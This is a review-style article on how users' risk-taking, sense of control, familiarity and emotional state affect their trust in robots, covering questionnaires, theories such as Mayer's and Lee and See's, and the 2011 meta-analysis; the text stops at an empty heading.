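# How users' risk-taking, sense of control, familiarity and emotional state affect their trust in robots

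## What trust in a robot is, and how user characteristics are measured

Trust in robots is a topic in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work and live alongside each other. Psychologists first studied trust between people. From the 1980s, researchers also studied operators' trust in automated machinery such as plant controllers and autopilots, and robotics researchers adopted their definitions and many of their questionnaires. Much of the work since then concerns the robot, including how often it fails, what it looks like and whether it explains its actions. But people trust the same robot doing the same thing to different degrees, partly because they differ in their willingness to take risks, how much control they want and feel they have, their experience with robots and how calm they are at the time.

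In an experiment at Ulm University in Germany, for example, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021, *More Than a Feeling*) introduced 34 volunteers to TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid robot with one arm and an adjustable height of 1.10 to 1.45 metres. The robot drove towards each volunteer from 3.70 metres away, and the volunteer said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. On the second approach, the median stopping distance was 0.19 metres, about the length of a hand. Two volunteers stopped the robot more than a metre away, and the researchers removed both from the analysis as statistical outliers. This is ordinary practice, but it excludes the two people most reluctant to let the robot come near.

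Their questionnaire answers were removed along with them, so any explanation of the gap is a guess. The robot may account for some of it, since it stood taller on some approaches than on others and held its arm out towards half of the volunteers. Perhaps one of the two avoids risks of every kind, or thought a collision likelier and more painful than the others did. Perhaps this person likes to be in control, believes that events mostly depend on luck and other people, or doubted that the word "stop" would work. The person may have arrived tense, felt threatened as the robot rolled closer, disliked robots in general, or been slow to trust any automated device. Other volunteers had a robot vacuum cleaner at home, while this one may never have stood near a robot before. Or the person may like more room, in which case the distance has nothing to do with trust.

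### Trust, and trust that fits the robot

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give a widely accepted definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, mention RIBA, a robot that lifts patients between a bed and a wheelchair. The patient meets both conditions, since they cannot be certain that the arms will hold and will get hurt if they do not. A visitor watching may admire or doubt the robot but is not vulnerable to its failure.

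*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See fit the two ideas into one sequence: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if time, workload and other constraints allow. Trust is the attitude in that sequence, and reliance on the machine is the behaviour. Many studies do not choose between these definitions, and ten of the 34 articles that de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* give no definition.

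Treating trust as an attitude lets researchers studying control ask whether a person's opinion of a robot changed or only the risk did. A volunteer who can stop the robot TIAGo with a word has less need to trust it. If that volunteer lets the robot come close, the stop word may have lowered the risk without changing the volunteer's opinion of the robot.

Researchers call a factor that tends to raise trust a facilitator and one that tends to lower it a barrier. Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Their examples of overtrust come from automation other than robots. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew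 of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A user characteristic associated with higher trust may therefore be helpful or harmful, depending on the robot. Trust can also be appropriate for one of a robot's functions but not another. For example, a person may be right to trust a robot to carry a tray of medicine but wrong to trust it to choose the medicine.

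### Traits, attitudes and passing states

Some user characteristics last for years and others for minutes. Miller and colleagues separate traits, which stay fairly constant across situations, from states, which depend on current circumstances. Attitudes lie somewhere between, because they have a target, such as robots, and can shift with new information. Measuring a trait may therefore help predict how somebody will respond to a robot next month, whereas measuring a state describes the person only at the time of the study.

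Propensity to trust is a trait, a person's general tendency to trust automated technology. Miller and colleagues used a short scale on which people rate statements such as "I usually trust automated technology until there is a reason not to." *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) describes a newer scale. Its developers collected 609 items from 52 existing questionnaires, rewrote them and cut them to 47, tested those on an online sample of 669 British adults, and kept 14. The underlying theory covers beliefs about whether automated systems are competent, well-meaning and honest, plus a "trusting stance", which includes a general willingness to accept uncertainty and risk. This willingness overlaps with risk propensity, so the wording may account for part of any relation between this scale and a risk questionnaire. Propensity to trust differs from trust in a particular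 robot, which researchers split into initial learned trust, held before any interaction, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during the interaction.

Negative attitudes toward robots are a general dislike of robots or unease about them. Researchers usually measure these attitudes with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS). A person's answers may not reflect how they feel about a particular robot. For example, someone could strongly agree with the statement "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions" and still have no objection to a robot that fetches a glass of water.

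Risk propensity, perceived risk and risk-taking are easily confused. Risk propensity is a person's stable tendency to take or avoid risks. Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is in a particular situation. Risk-taking is what the person does when something is at stake, such as following a robot's advice. People who perceive the same risk may act differently, as when two skiers agree that a slope is dangerous but only one goes down it.

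The best-known questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), lists risky activities. *Nonlinear Relations Between Resting Heart Rate Measures and Health Risk Behavior* (2026) used a version in which people rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to do things such as drive without a seat belt or ski down a run beyond their ability. DOSPERT can also measure perceived risk. *Testing Risk-Taking Behavior in Chinese Undergraduate Students* (2014) describes the older 40-item form, in which people can rate the same activities a second time for how risky they seem. Some of the scores may be less reliable than others. In the heart-rate study, the six recreational items had an internal consistency of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the items all measure the same thing. The six health and safety items reached only 0.47, so people who accepted one health risk did not reliably accept the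 others. Neither set of items covers the risk of standing in the path of a moving robot.

Other questionnaires measure how much people like risk in general. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) used one of these, the General Risk Propensity Scale, and added questions about people's attraction to risks in areas such as finance or health. It separately measured how often they took risks, which their general risk preference predicted poorly.

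The Balloon Analogue Risk Task measures risk-taking with a game instead of self-description. A person pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds a little money to a temporary pot. Any pump may burst the balloon and wipe out the pot, but the person can stop and bank the money at any time. The score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Researchers infer risk propensity from the risks people take with these small sums of money.

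Desire for control, locus of control and sense of control are different things. Desire for control is a trait, the degree to which a person wants to control the events in their life. It is usually measured with the Desirability of Control Scale, which Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published in 1979. One of its statements is about preferring a job with a lot of control over what one does and when. Locus of control is a stable belief about whether outcomes depend on oneself (internal) or on outside forces (external). Julian Rotter's 1966 questionnaire measures it by having people choose between paired statements, such as one that attributes misfortune to bad luck and one that attributes it to people's own mistakes. A person can have both a strong desire for control and an external locus, wanting to control events but believing they have little influence over them. Sense of control is the feeling,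 in a particular situation, that one can influence what the robot does and stop it. The same person may feel in control with TIAGo, which stops on a spoken command, and lose that feeling a minute later beside a machine with no obvious off switch.

Felt safety, or perceived safety, is the user's feeling of not being threatened or stressed by a robot. Researchers often measure it with the perceived-safety part of the Godspeed questionnaires, where people rate their feelings between opposites such as anxious and relaxed. State anxiety is tension and apprehension at a given moment, rather than a lasting anxious disposition. It is closely related to felt safety but need not concern the robot. For example, an exam the next morning can cause it. Miller and colleagues measured it with the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, whose statements include "I feel tense" and "I am calm."

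Felt safety has a third name, psychological safety, which causes confusion because the term also has another meaning. De Souza and colleagues say that a robot's designers should provide psychological safety as well as physical safety, partly by fostering trust and well-being. In organisational research, where Amy Edmondson's work made the term familiar, it means that members of a team feel free to speak up, admit mistakes and ask for help. A factory worker could feel at ease beside a robot arm but be afraid to tell the supervisor that it keeps dropping parts.

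Familiarity is prior experience with robots in general, or with the robot in question. Studies mostly measure it by asking participants, and those who call themselves experienced may only have used a robot vacuum cleaner. Half of the 28 people whom Miller and colleagues kept in their analysis called themselves experienced with robots. Ten of them had used robot vacuum cleaners, five had dealt with industrial robots, and none had dealt with a humanoid service robot.

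No single standard instrument measures personal preferences, such as how close a robot should come or how much it should do unasked. Researchers sometimes use trust to help explain these preferences. For example, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots that act on their own initiative, includes a trust score in each user's profile.

### Asking people and watching them

*RobotEQ 3.0* measures trust with the simplest form of the usual method. People rate four statements, such as "I can trust the robot system," from 1 to 7, and the trust score is the average. The statements come from a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, the most cited in the field.

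Trust questionnaires differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people estimate things like the percentage of the time that the robot was reliable. The other scale comes from research on industrial robots and includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy," which comes very close to measuring felt safety. If a study measures trust with the second scale and finds that trust is associated with felt safety, the association is partly due to this overlap. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of robots handing objects to people, measured trust and felt safety separately. One questionnaire rated the robot's competence, reliability and benevolence, and another rated the safety of having one's hand near the gripper.

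Trust ratings also depend on when they are taken. *Framing Factors* (Cameron, Aitken and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Desai and colleagues had people rate their trust every 25 seconds while they controlled a robot. In questionnaires afterwards, the same people gave too much weight to the beginning and end of the run.

Researchers can instead measure trust by watching what people do. Cameron and colleagues collect several such measures. Bainbridge and colleagues treated obeying a robot's request to put books in the garbage as a sign of trust, and also recorded how close people walked to the robot. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, a robot told volunteers to throw mail in the dustbin, type somebody else's password into a laptop, and pour orange juice into a potted plant. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) adds two more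 measures, handing a task over to the robot and response time. It also covers bodily signals such as heart rate, which can be recorded without asking people anything but are hard to interpret, since a pulse can quicken for many reasons.

In Miller and colleagues' study, volunteers' stated trust in the robot TIAGo was barely related to how close they let it come before stopping it. The standard way to check for such a link is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Zero means no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one goes up as the other goes down. State anxiety and initial learned trust correlated at −0.59, meaning that tenser people tended to trust TIAGo less before it moved. The correlations between stopping distance and trust ran from −0.19 to 0.26, and none was statistically reliable. The two volunteers who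 stopped the robot at a metre may therefore have trusted it as much as anyone else did, though with only 28 people the study could have missed a modest link.

In Salem and colleagues' experiment, too, how trustworthy people said the robot was was unrelated to whether they followed its instructions. The largest collection of results covers automation, not robots specifically. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered published correlations between questionnaire trust and actual dependence on an automated system, and found a weighted average of 0.15. The two measures therefore share about 2 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the 0.71 came from a group of six people, so part of the spread is noise from small studies. The published review that followed,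 Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence in experiments that made the automation more reliable. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites some individual studies that find a strong relation and others that do not.

Mayer and colleagues had earlier offered a reason for such gaps. In their model, people weigh trust against perceived risk and act only if the trust is greater. Two people with the same opinion of TIAGo will therefore stop it at different distances if one of them thinks a collision would hurt more. People also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when somebody else will punish the other party for misbehaving. Lee and See add that workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine. An overstretched operator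 may hand a job to a machine they don't much trust, while a self-confident operator may do the job themselves even if the machine is trustworthy.

Gul and colleagues note that some of Salem's volunteers obeyed the robot out of enthusiasm for taking part in a scientific experiment, and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. In a laboratory, someone who pours juice on a plant at a robot's request may therefore be trusting the university rather than the robot. A single decision to rely on a machine also reveals little about trust because, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) argues, people who think highly of the machine and people who don't can make the same decision. The paper also criticises many questionnaires for mixing trust as an attitude with trust as an intention.

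A person with high risk propensity may follow a robot's advice more often than a cautious person without trusting it more. A study that records only whether people follow the advice therefore cannot separate the effects of risk propensity and trust. One that uses only a trust questionnaire may miss the effect of risk propensity on behaviour. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort methods by the part of Mayer's model that each one captures. Self-reports measure propensity to trust, judgements of trustworthiness and trust itself, while behavioural measures capture risk-taking. They list no measure of perceived risk, although the model depends on it.

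### How studies express an effect

Researchers often report the gap between two groups, such as users with and without a stop button, as a standardised difference, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. This lets them compare studies that used different questionnaires. They can also use it to compare scores from two points in time. Average trust in TIAGo rose from 5.10 out of 7 before the first approach to 5.54 after the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the rise was roughly half a standard deviation. A correlation of 0.15, like Patton's average, corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.3.

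Mediation means that one factor works through another. Miller and colleagues found that people with a higher propensity to trust felt less anxious, that less anxious people had more initial learned trust, and that anxiety accounted for the link between propensity and trust. This order is an assumption, however, because the volunteers reported their anxiety and trust in the same sitting, and distrusting a robot may make people anxious.

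Moderation means that one factor changes the strength of another's effect. Mayer and colleagues suggest that propensity to trust is a moderator, so signs that someone is able and well-meaning matter more to people who are inclined to trust. A series of successful handovers with a robot might then quickly increase a trusting user's trust in it but barely change a wary user's. Moderation can also hide an effect. If a stop button reassures people with a strong desire for control but unsettles people who had not thought of the robot as dangerous, its average effect may be near zero even though it affected nearly everyone.

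## Theories of how user characteristics affect trust

Researchers took most of their theories of trust in robots from studies of colleagues at work and of operators in automated plants. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) questions an assumption behind this borrowing, that people come to trust intelligent machines and each other through the same psychological processes. In all of these theories, trust depends on both the user and the machine. They differ on how long a user's characteristics continue to affect trust once the robot is at work, and on whether being able to stop a robot makes people trust it more or just makes trust less necessary.

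### Weighing trust against risk

Mayer and colleagues wrote about managers and employees, but their model can also describe a user's trust in a household robot. In the model, trust depends on the user's propensity to trust, which is all they have to go on before learning anything about the robot, and on their judgement of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted these judgements to machines, which have no intentions of their own. In their version, users judge a machine's performance (how well it does the job), its process (whether the way it works suits the job) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do).

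The user lets the robot carry the soup when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk more narrowly than other researchers, leaving out anything that concerns the other party. The heat of the soup, a toddler on the floor and the benefit of having both hands free count towards perceived risk. The chance that this particular robot will drop things does not, because it is already reflected in the user's trust. Their example of risk without trust is a farmer who plants a crop. The farmer takes a risk on the rain but has no relationship with the weather, and so does not trust it in their sense.

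This narrow definition is hard to apply in a questionnaire. If researchers ask how likely a robot is to hurt someone, the answers mix trust and risk. If they then find that people who perceive more risk trust the robot less, they may partly have measured the same doubt twice.

In this model, greater perceived risk makes people less likely to rely on the robot but does not change their trust. Trust should also affect behaviour only when it crosses the level of perceived risk. If perceived risk is 4 on some scale, a rise in trust from 1 to 3 has no observable effect, but a rise from 3 to 5 changes the decision. This is difficult to test because trust and perceived risk have no common unit. Researchers can check that more trust and less perceived risk both go with more reliance, but not that reliance starts where the two are equal. Mayer and colleagues insist that researchers measure risk-taking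 by what people do, and they treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk. A user who lets the robot carry the soup but walks alongside with a hand under the pan takes less risk than one who stays seated.

If the soup arrives safely, the user then thinks better of the robot's ability, and if it spills, the user thinks worse of it. Familiarity can also affect perceived risk, which the user weighs against trust. Mayer and colleagues cite a 1992 review by Sitkin and Pablo that lists familiarity with a type of problem among the influences on perceived risk. Someone who has used kitchen robots for years may therefore let a new one carry the soup because the job seems less dangerous, without trusting the new robot any more than a novice would.

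The model does not include risk propensity as a separate factor, but researchers could add it in two ways. Cautious people might act only when their trust exceeds the perceived risk by a larger margin, which would change their behaviour but not their trust ratings. Alternatively, risk propensity could be part of propensity to trust, as in Thielmann and Hilbig's (2015) theory of trust between people, which *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* describes. Risk-takers would then give a robot higher trust ratings before it had done anything.

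### From a general tendency to trust in one robot

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into layers, and in 2020 Kraus combined their model with Lee and See's in a framework called the Three Stages of Trust. Miller and colleagues, including Kraus, explain how each stage leads to the next. People's propensity to trust automated technology develops from their personality, culture, general attitudes to technology and history of using it. For example, someone whose devices have mostly worked will tend to expect the next one to work too.

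When a person hears about or sees a particular robot, they combine this expectation with the available cues about its reputation, purpose, process, performance and appearance to form initial learned trust. These cues can include a neighbour's opinion or a scuffed casing. Once the interaction starts, the user compares what the robot does with what they expected, and the larger the discrepancy, the more their trust changes. This changing trust is called dynamic learned trust. Hoff and Bashir also include a layer for situational influences such as workload, whereas Miller and colleagues treat the situation as a moderator of the other effects.

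A simple example shows why dispositions should matter most at the start. Suppose that Anna's initial learned trust in the soup robot is 6 out of 7, that Ben's is 3, and that the robot's work merits a 5. Suppose also that each delivery moves a user's trust a third of the way towards 5, a rate invented for this example because the framework does not specify one. The difference between Anna's and Ben's ratings then shrinks from 3 points to 2 after one delivery (about 5.7 and 3.7) and to less than 1 after three (about 5.3 and 4.4). The Beta model of trust updating, which keeps a running count of a robot's successes and failures, works in a similar way.

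Anna's trust fell even though the robot did nothing wrong, because she had expected too much of it. Miller and colleagues predict that trust rises with repeated error-free contact, but in the example this holds only for users like Ben who start out doubtful. Familiarity raises some people's trust and lowers others', and in both cases their trust becomes better calibrated.

Lee and See agree that predisposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous, but they also explain why its effects might last or even grow. People who do not trust a machine do not use it, so they get little evidence that could change their minds. If Ben lets the robot carry soup only once his trust reaches 4, he never sees a delivery and stays at 3, while Anna settles near 5. According to Lee and See, a small difference in predisposition can lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand.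 The first operator's trust may then grow substantially while the second's declines.

Whether early differences fade or grow therefore depends on whether people can watch a machine without relying on it. Operators can ignore software that highlights possible targets on a screen and still see how often it is right. But they can observe an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump, which may be one reason why trust in such controllers does not fully recover after their reliability improves. Similarly, a sceptical nurse can watch a delivery robot for weeks without using it, but patients learn little about how a lifting robot's arms feel until it picks them up.

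A high propensity to trust need not lead to overtrust. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's complacency, meaning their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they present this as an idea to investigate. A person's propensity to trust may also change over time. On Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people, scores taken seven months apart correlated at only 0.56.

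### Feelings as evidence about the robot

According to the affect-as-information model, people use their current feelings as evidence when they judge something. Miller and colleagues apply this to first meetings with robots. Someone who has never seen the robot work has little other evidence, so if they feel tense, they take the tension as a sign that there is something to be wary of, and their initial learned trust is lower than if they felt calm. Tension with another cause, such as an exam, might also lower trust, unless the person realises where it comes from and discounts it.

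As the robot hands over more objects, users gain more direct evidence about it and rely less on their feelings. Miller and colleagues therefore predict that the relation between state anxiety and trust weakens with repeated interaction. They cite an earlier study of automation in which users' feelings mattered most at first and cues about performance mattered more later. On this theory, anxiety should lose its influence on trust even in users who stay anxious.

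Anxiety could also have a longer-lasting effect. Miller and colleagues note that anxiety directs people's attention to whatever provokes it. A nervous user may watch the robot's gripper and hardly notice that the last ten handovers went smoothly, so more contact would not give that user more reassuring evidence.

Lee and See also expect emotion to have a lasting effect on trust. They propose that people come to trust a machine by weighing evidence, by putting it in a familiar category, and through their feelings. In their account, feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. They cite experiments with a gambling game in which healthy players' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose before risky choices. The players began to avoid those choices before they could say the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could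 still reason well, did much worse at the game.

The two accounts are compatible if they concern different feelings. The tension a user brings to the first meeting may stop affecting trust within an hour, while a robot that lurches after months of work can still frighten people and lose their trust. To test whether emotion matters less over time, researchers would need to know what caused the emotion.

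### Whether control replaces trust or supports it

Mayer and colleagues define trust independently of control, so in their model a stop button lowers perceived risk but doesn't change trust. They add that strong controls can hinder trust from developing, because people attribute the other party's good behaviour to the controls. For example, a worker might stand beside a robot arm with a speed limiter and a light curtain, a sensor that halts the arm when somebody reaches in. After a year without an accident, the worker may have learned that the safeguards work but little about the arm itself. Lee and See cite a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan that fits this argument. In that study, trust between people declined substantially when the binding contracts that had governed their relationship were no longer in place.

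Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, argue that control can increase or decrease trust, depending on the circumstances. It can increase trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. For example, an employee who knows that an inspector is coming may do better work, which gives the employer good reason to expect it. Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish control that prevents mistakes from control that limits the damage afterwards. A speed limiter is the first kind, and an emergency stop is mostly the second.

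In a later paper, *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) add that controls and guarantees can give a person enough trust to go ahead when trust in the other party's willingness and competence would not be enough. The person must then trust the control itself. For example, a stop button does not reassure a user who doubts that it works.

Part of this dispute is about what the user trusts. Mayer and colleagues mean trust in the robot alone, while Falcone and Castelfranchi include trust in the robot together with its safeguards. A user could easily have little trust in the robot alone but plenty in the robot with its safeguards. The argument about effectiveness also supports the idea that control raises trust in the robot alone, because a user who can correct a robot's path will see it succeed more often. The argument about willingness does not apply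 to robots, since they do not try harder when somebody is checking on them.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, control can also build trust. A stop button lowers perceived risk, so a doubtful user tries the robot, sees it succeed, and thinks better of its ability. This works only if the user credits the success to the robot and not the button. If the robot has worked for a month without anyone pressing the button, the user has little reason to credit the button. A speed limiter is always active, so the user cannot tell what the robot would do without it. A stop button should therefore build more trust in the robot itself than a speed limiter does. Researchers could test this by removing each safeguard after a month and seeing whether people still rely on the robot.

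Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, treat trust as a kind of sense of control. They start from active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep its predictions accurate. When somebody moves an arm, a match between the expected and actual sensations produces the feeling of having caused the movement. Schoeller and colleagues extend this to machines. A user who gives a robot a command predicts its response, and each correct prediction makes the user more confident about what the robot will do next. In their account, this confidence is trust. A confident user can plan several steps ahead with the robot, while a user who cannot predict it can plan only the next step, feels uneasy and tends to go back to doing the job by hand.

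In this theory, trust grows out of control, so the two do not conflict. The influence the user could have over the robot matters, not how much they exercise, so a stop button counts even if nobody presses it. The user must also see the result of their actions promptly, since delay weakens the sense of control. Emotion has a different role than in affect-as-information. People feel bad when their prediction errors grow unexpectedly, so being unable to predict the robot makes them uneasy, and the unease makes them even less inclined to work with it. With experience, users move from being able to predict the robot, to depending on it, to a kind of faith in it. Schoeller and colleagues suggest that boredom may be a sign of relying on the robot too much.

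Mayer and colleagues had already objected to equating trust with predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust that boss with bad news. Similarly, a robot that drops every third plate is predictable, but people would not trust it with plates. Schoeller and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the predictable behaviour also be beneficial, but then trust depends on the benefit as well as on the feeling of control. They call their account somewhat hypothetical and report no experiment. They propose estimating how confident people are in their predictions by fitting mathematical models to their choices in controlled interactions, then comparing the estimates with existing measures of trust.

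Lee and Moray (1994) studied another kind of control, the option of doing the job oneself. According to Lee and See's summary of their theory, operators compare their trust in an automatic controller with their confidence in their own ability. They tend to take over when self-confidence is higher and hand over when trust is higher. Trust and reliance also depend on their own past levels, so a fault has its largest effect immediately and a diminishing effect afterwards. An equation that included these past levels accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Patton describes a small body of research on people who can switch automation on and off, which suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects their choice, but the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not.

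According to this theory, people rely on a machine less when they know the task well and more when they know the machine well. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well. In another study, pilots, who were used to automation, handed tasks over more readily than students, who were more sure of themselves. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

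Lee and Moray's theory suits robots that do jobs their users could do themselves, such as carrying soup, but it does not apply to patients who cannot get out of bed without a lifting robot. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a paper about AI software, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) also expect attitudes other than trust to affect whether people use a system.

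None of these theories specifically includes desire for control or locus of control, but both could naturally be treated as moderators. A stop button should matter more to people who like to be in charge, and less to people who believe that pressing it would make no difference. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, found that desire for control did not affect how far 56 adults adopted the answers of iCub, a humanoid robot, but people have little to stop when a robot is answering questions.

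The theories make these predictions:

| Theory | User characteristic | Predicted direction | Predicted change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Propensity to trust | Raises trust | Strongest before the user knows anything about the robot |
| Mayer and colleagues | Perceived risk | Lowers risk-taking, not trust | Varies with the situation |
| Mayer and colleagues | Control over the robot | Lowers perceived risk; strong controls can hinder trust | Trust may stay low while the user credits the safeguards |
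| Hoff and Bashir; Kraus | Propensity to trust | Raises initial learned trust | Fades as the user sees the robot work |
| Hoff and Bashir; Kraus | Familiarity with the robot | Raises or lowers trust, depending on what the user expected | Trust moves towards what the robot can do |
| Lee and See | Propensity to trust | Raises trust and reliance | Can grow if distrustful users avoid the robot |
| Affect-as-information | State anxiety | Lowers initial learned trust | Fades as the user sees the robot work |
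| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Control over the robot | Raises or lowers trust, depending on the circumstances | Not specified |
| Schoeller and colleagues | Sense of control and familiarity | Raise trust | Grows with predictability and may end in overtrust |
| Lee and Moray | Self-confidence | Lowers reliance, not trust | Shifts gradually, as past trust and reliance carry over |

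## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

Researchers who combined earlier studies disagree about how much users' characteristics affect trust in robots. De Souza and colleagues reviewed 34 articles published between 2014 and 2024 and call these characteristics "pivotal". They include risk-taking, control, psychological safety, emotional state, familiarity and preferences among them. But Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, found "little evidence" that human factors have any effect.

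Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. In their systematic review, De Souza and colleagues searched databases with fixed terms, kept the articles that met fixed criteria, and sorted the factors those articles mentioned. Hancock and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which averages the numerical results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers can mention a factor often even though it has little effect, and overlook one that has a large effect.

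### Counting the articles that name a factor

De Souza and colleagues' searches returned 258 articles, which they cut to 34. They grouped the factors in those articles into facilitators and barriers. Each user characteristic appears in only a few articles: familiarity in four or five, the need for control in three, the willingness to take risks in two, emotional state in two and psychological safety in one. Two articles list anxiety as a barrier, and one lists fear and stress. Some articles name several of these characteristics, so the whole list comes from only about ten articles.

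Some of those articles did not test anything. One of the three on the need for control is a theoretical paper by Schoeller and colleagues, and the one on psychological safety proposes a taxonomy. De Souza and colleagues give no effect sizes for any characteristic, so their counts cannot show how much familiarity or emotional state matters, or which matters more. They acknowledge that the effect of individual factors is hard to quantify.

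Definitions of trust also differ across the articles. Ten articles give none, ten use their own, six use Lee and See's, and two use Mayer and colleagues'. About a quarter measured trust with questions the researchers wrote themselves, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Two articles that both name familiarity as a facilitator may therefore concern different kinds of trust. "Pivotal" is best read as meaning that researchers often consider these characteristics important, not that the characteristics have large effects.

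### What the 2011 meta-analysis averaged

Hancock and colleagues started with 168 articles. They discarded 78 about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that reported no data, and 29 that either did not measure trust as an outcome or gave too few numbers. That left 19 articles from 1996 to 2010, ten of which reported correlations.

Human factors had an average correlation with trust of 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.19). Robot performance, which includes reliability and failure rate, had an average correlation of 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43). On these figures, human factors share less than 1 per cent of their variation with trust, and robot performance shares about 12 per cent.

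The experiments gave an even smaller figure for human factors, a standardised difference of −0.02, based on just two studies. One compared men and women and found a difference of 0.01. The other compared age groups and found a difference of −0.88, with older adults trusting robots less. These results average −0.02 only if the age study gets about 3 per cent of the weight, so the published figure may be a mistake. Neither study measured anything other than age or gender that could explain why some people trust robots more than others.

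The correlations cover more topics, but few of them are characteristics that de Souza and colleagues list. Hancock and colleagues' appendix has 17 human-related correlations from seven papers. Six concern attitudes towards robots, four personality traits, four attention or engagement, two comfort with the robot, and one demographics. None concerns risk propensity, control, state anxiety or prior experience. Their classification scheme has a category for prior experience but not for the other three. Comfort, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.61, is the closest to felt safety.

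The 17 correlations range from −0.52 to 0.77. Both extremes come from papers on robots and culture, one on attitudes towards robots and the other on personality. The plain average is about 0.26, which is medium by Hancock and colleagues' benchmarks. They got 0.09 by giving more weight to more precise results. This method is standard and usually better, but with seven papers the weighted average can depend on one or two large studies.

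Averaging these results also hides how much they vary. Hancock and colleagues estimated that chance differences between samples account for only about 11 per cent of the variance in the correlations between human factors and trust. The remaining variance of 0.13 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.36, four times the average correlation. Human factors could therefore raise trust considerably in some situations and lower it in others, or some traits could raise it while others lower it.

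The published interval of 0.00 to 0.19 is too narrow if the seven papers are a sample from such a varied set of situations. Dividing the standard deviation of 0.36 by the square root of seven gives a standard error of 0.14 and a rough interval of −0.18 to 0.36. For robot performance, which had five papers and even more varied results, the same calculation gives about −0.23 to 0.91. These intervals overlap too much to conclude from the 2011 correlations that the robot's performance matters more than the user.

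Some of the performance results come from studies of automation rather than robots, although Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude such studies. One of the five papers covers pilots' opinions of cockpit automation and has the highest correlation in the set, 0.86. Another, on automation and the detection of deception, has the next five, from 0.48 to 0.69. The other three papers have correlations between −0.44 and 0.31. Much of the difference between 0.34 and 0.09 therefore comes from the studies of automation. Experiments in which researchers deliberately made robots more or less reliable are better evidence that performance matters.

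Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that individual differences are unimportant, because they had few studies to draw on. They also pointed out that the studies nearly always measured trust once, with a questionnaire, and did not make anyone vulnerable to a robot. Participants mostly rated whether they would trust the robot in a risky situation. If nothing is at stake, a person's willingness to take risks is unlikely to affect the answer. Outside the laboratory, the stakes can determine whether people use a robot at all. The US military sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations.

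### The 2020 update

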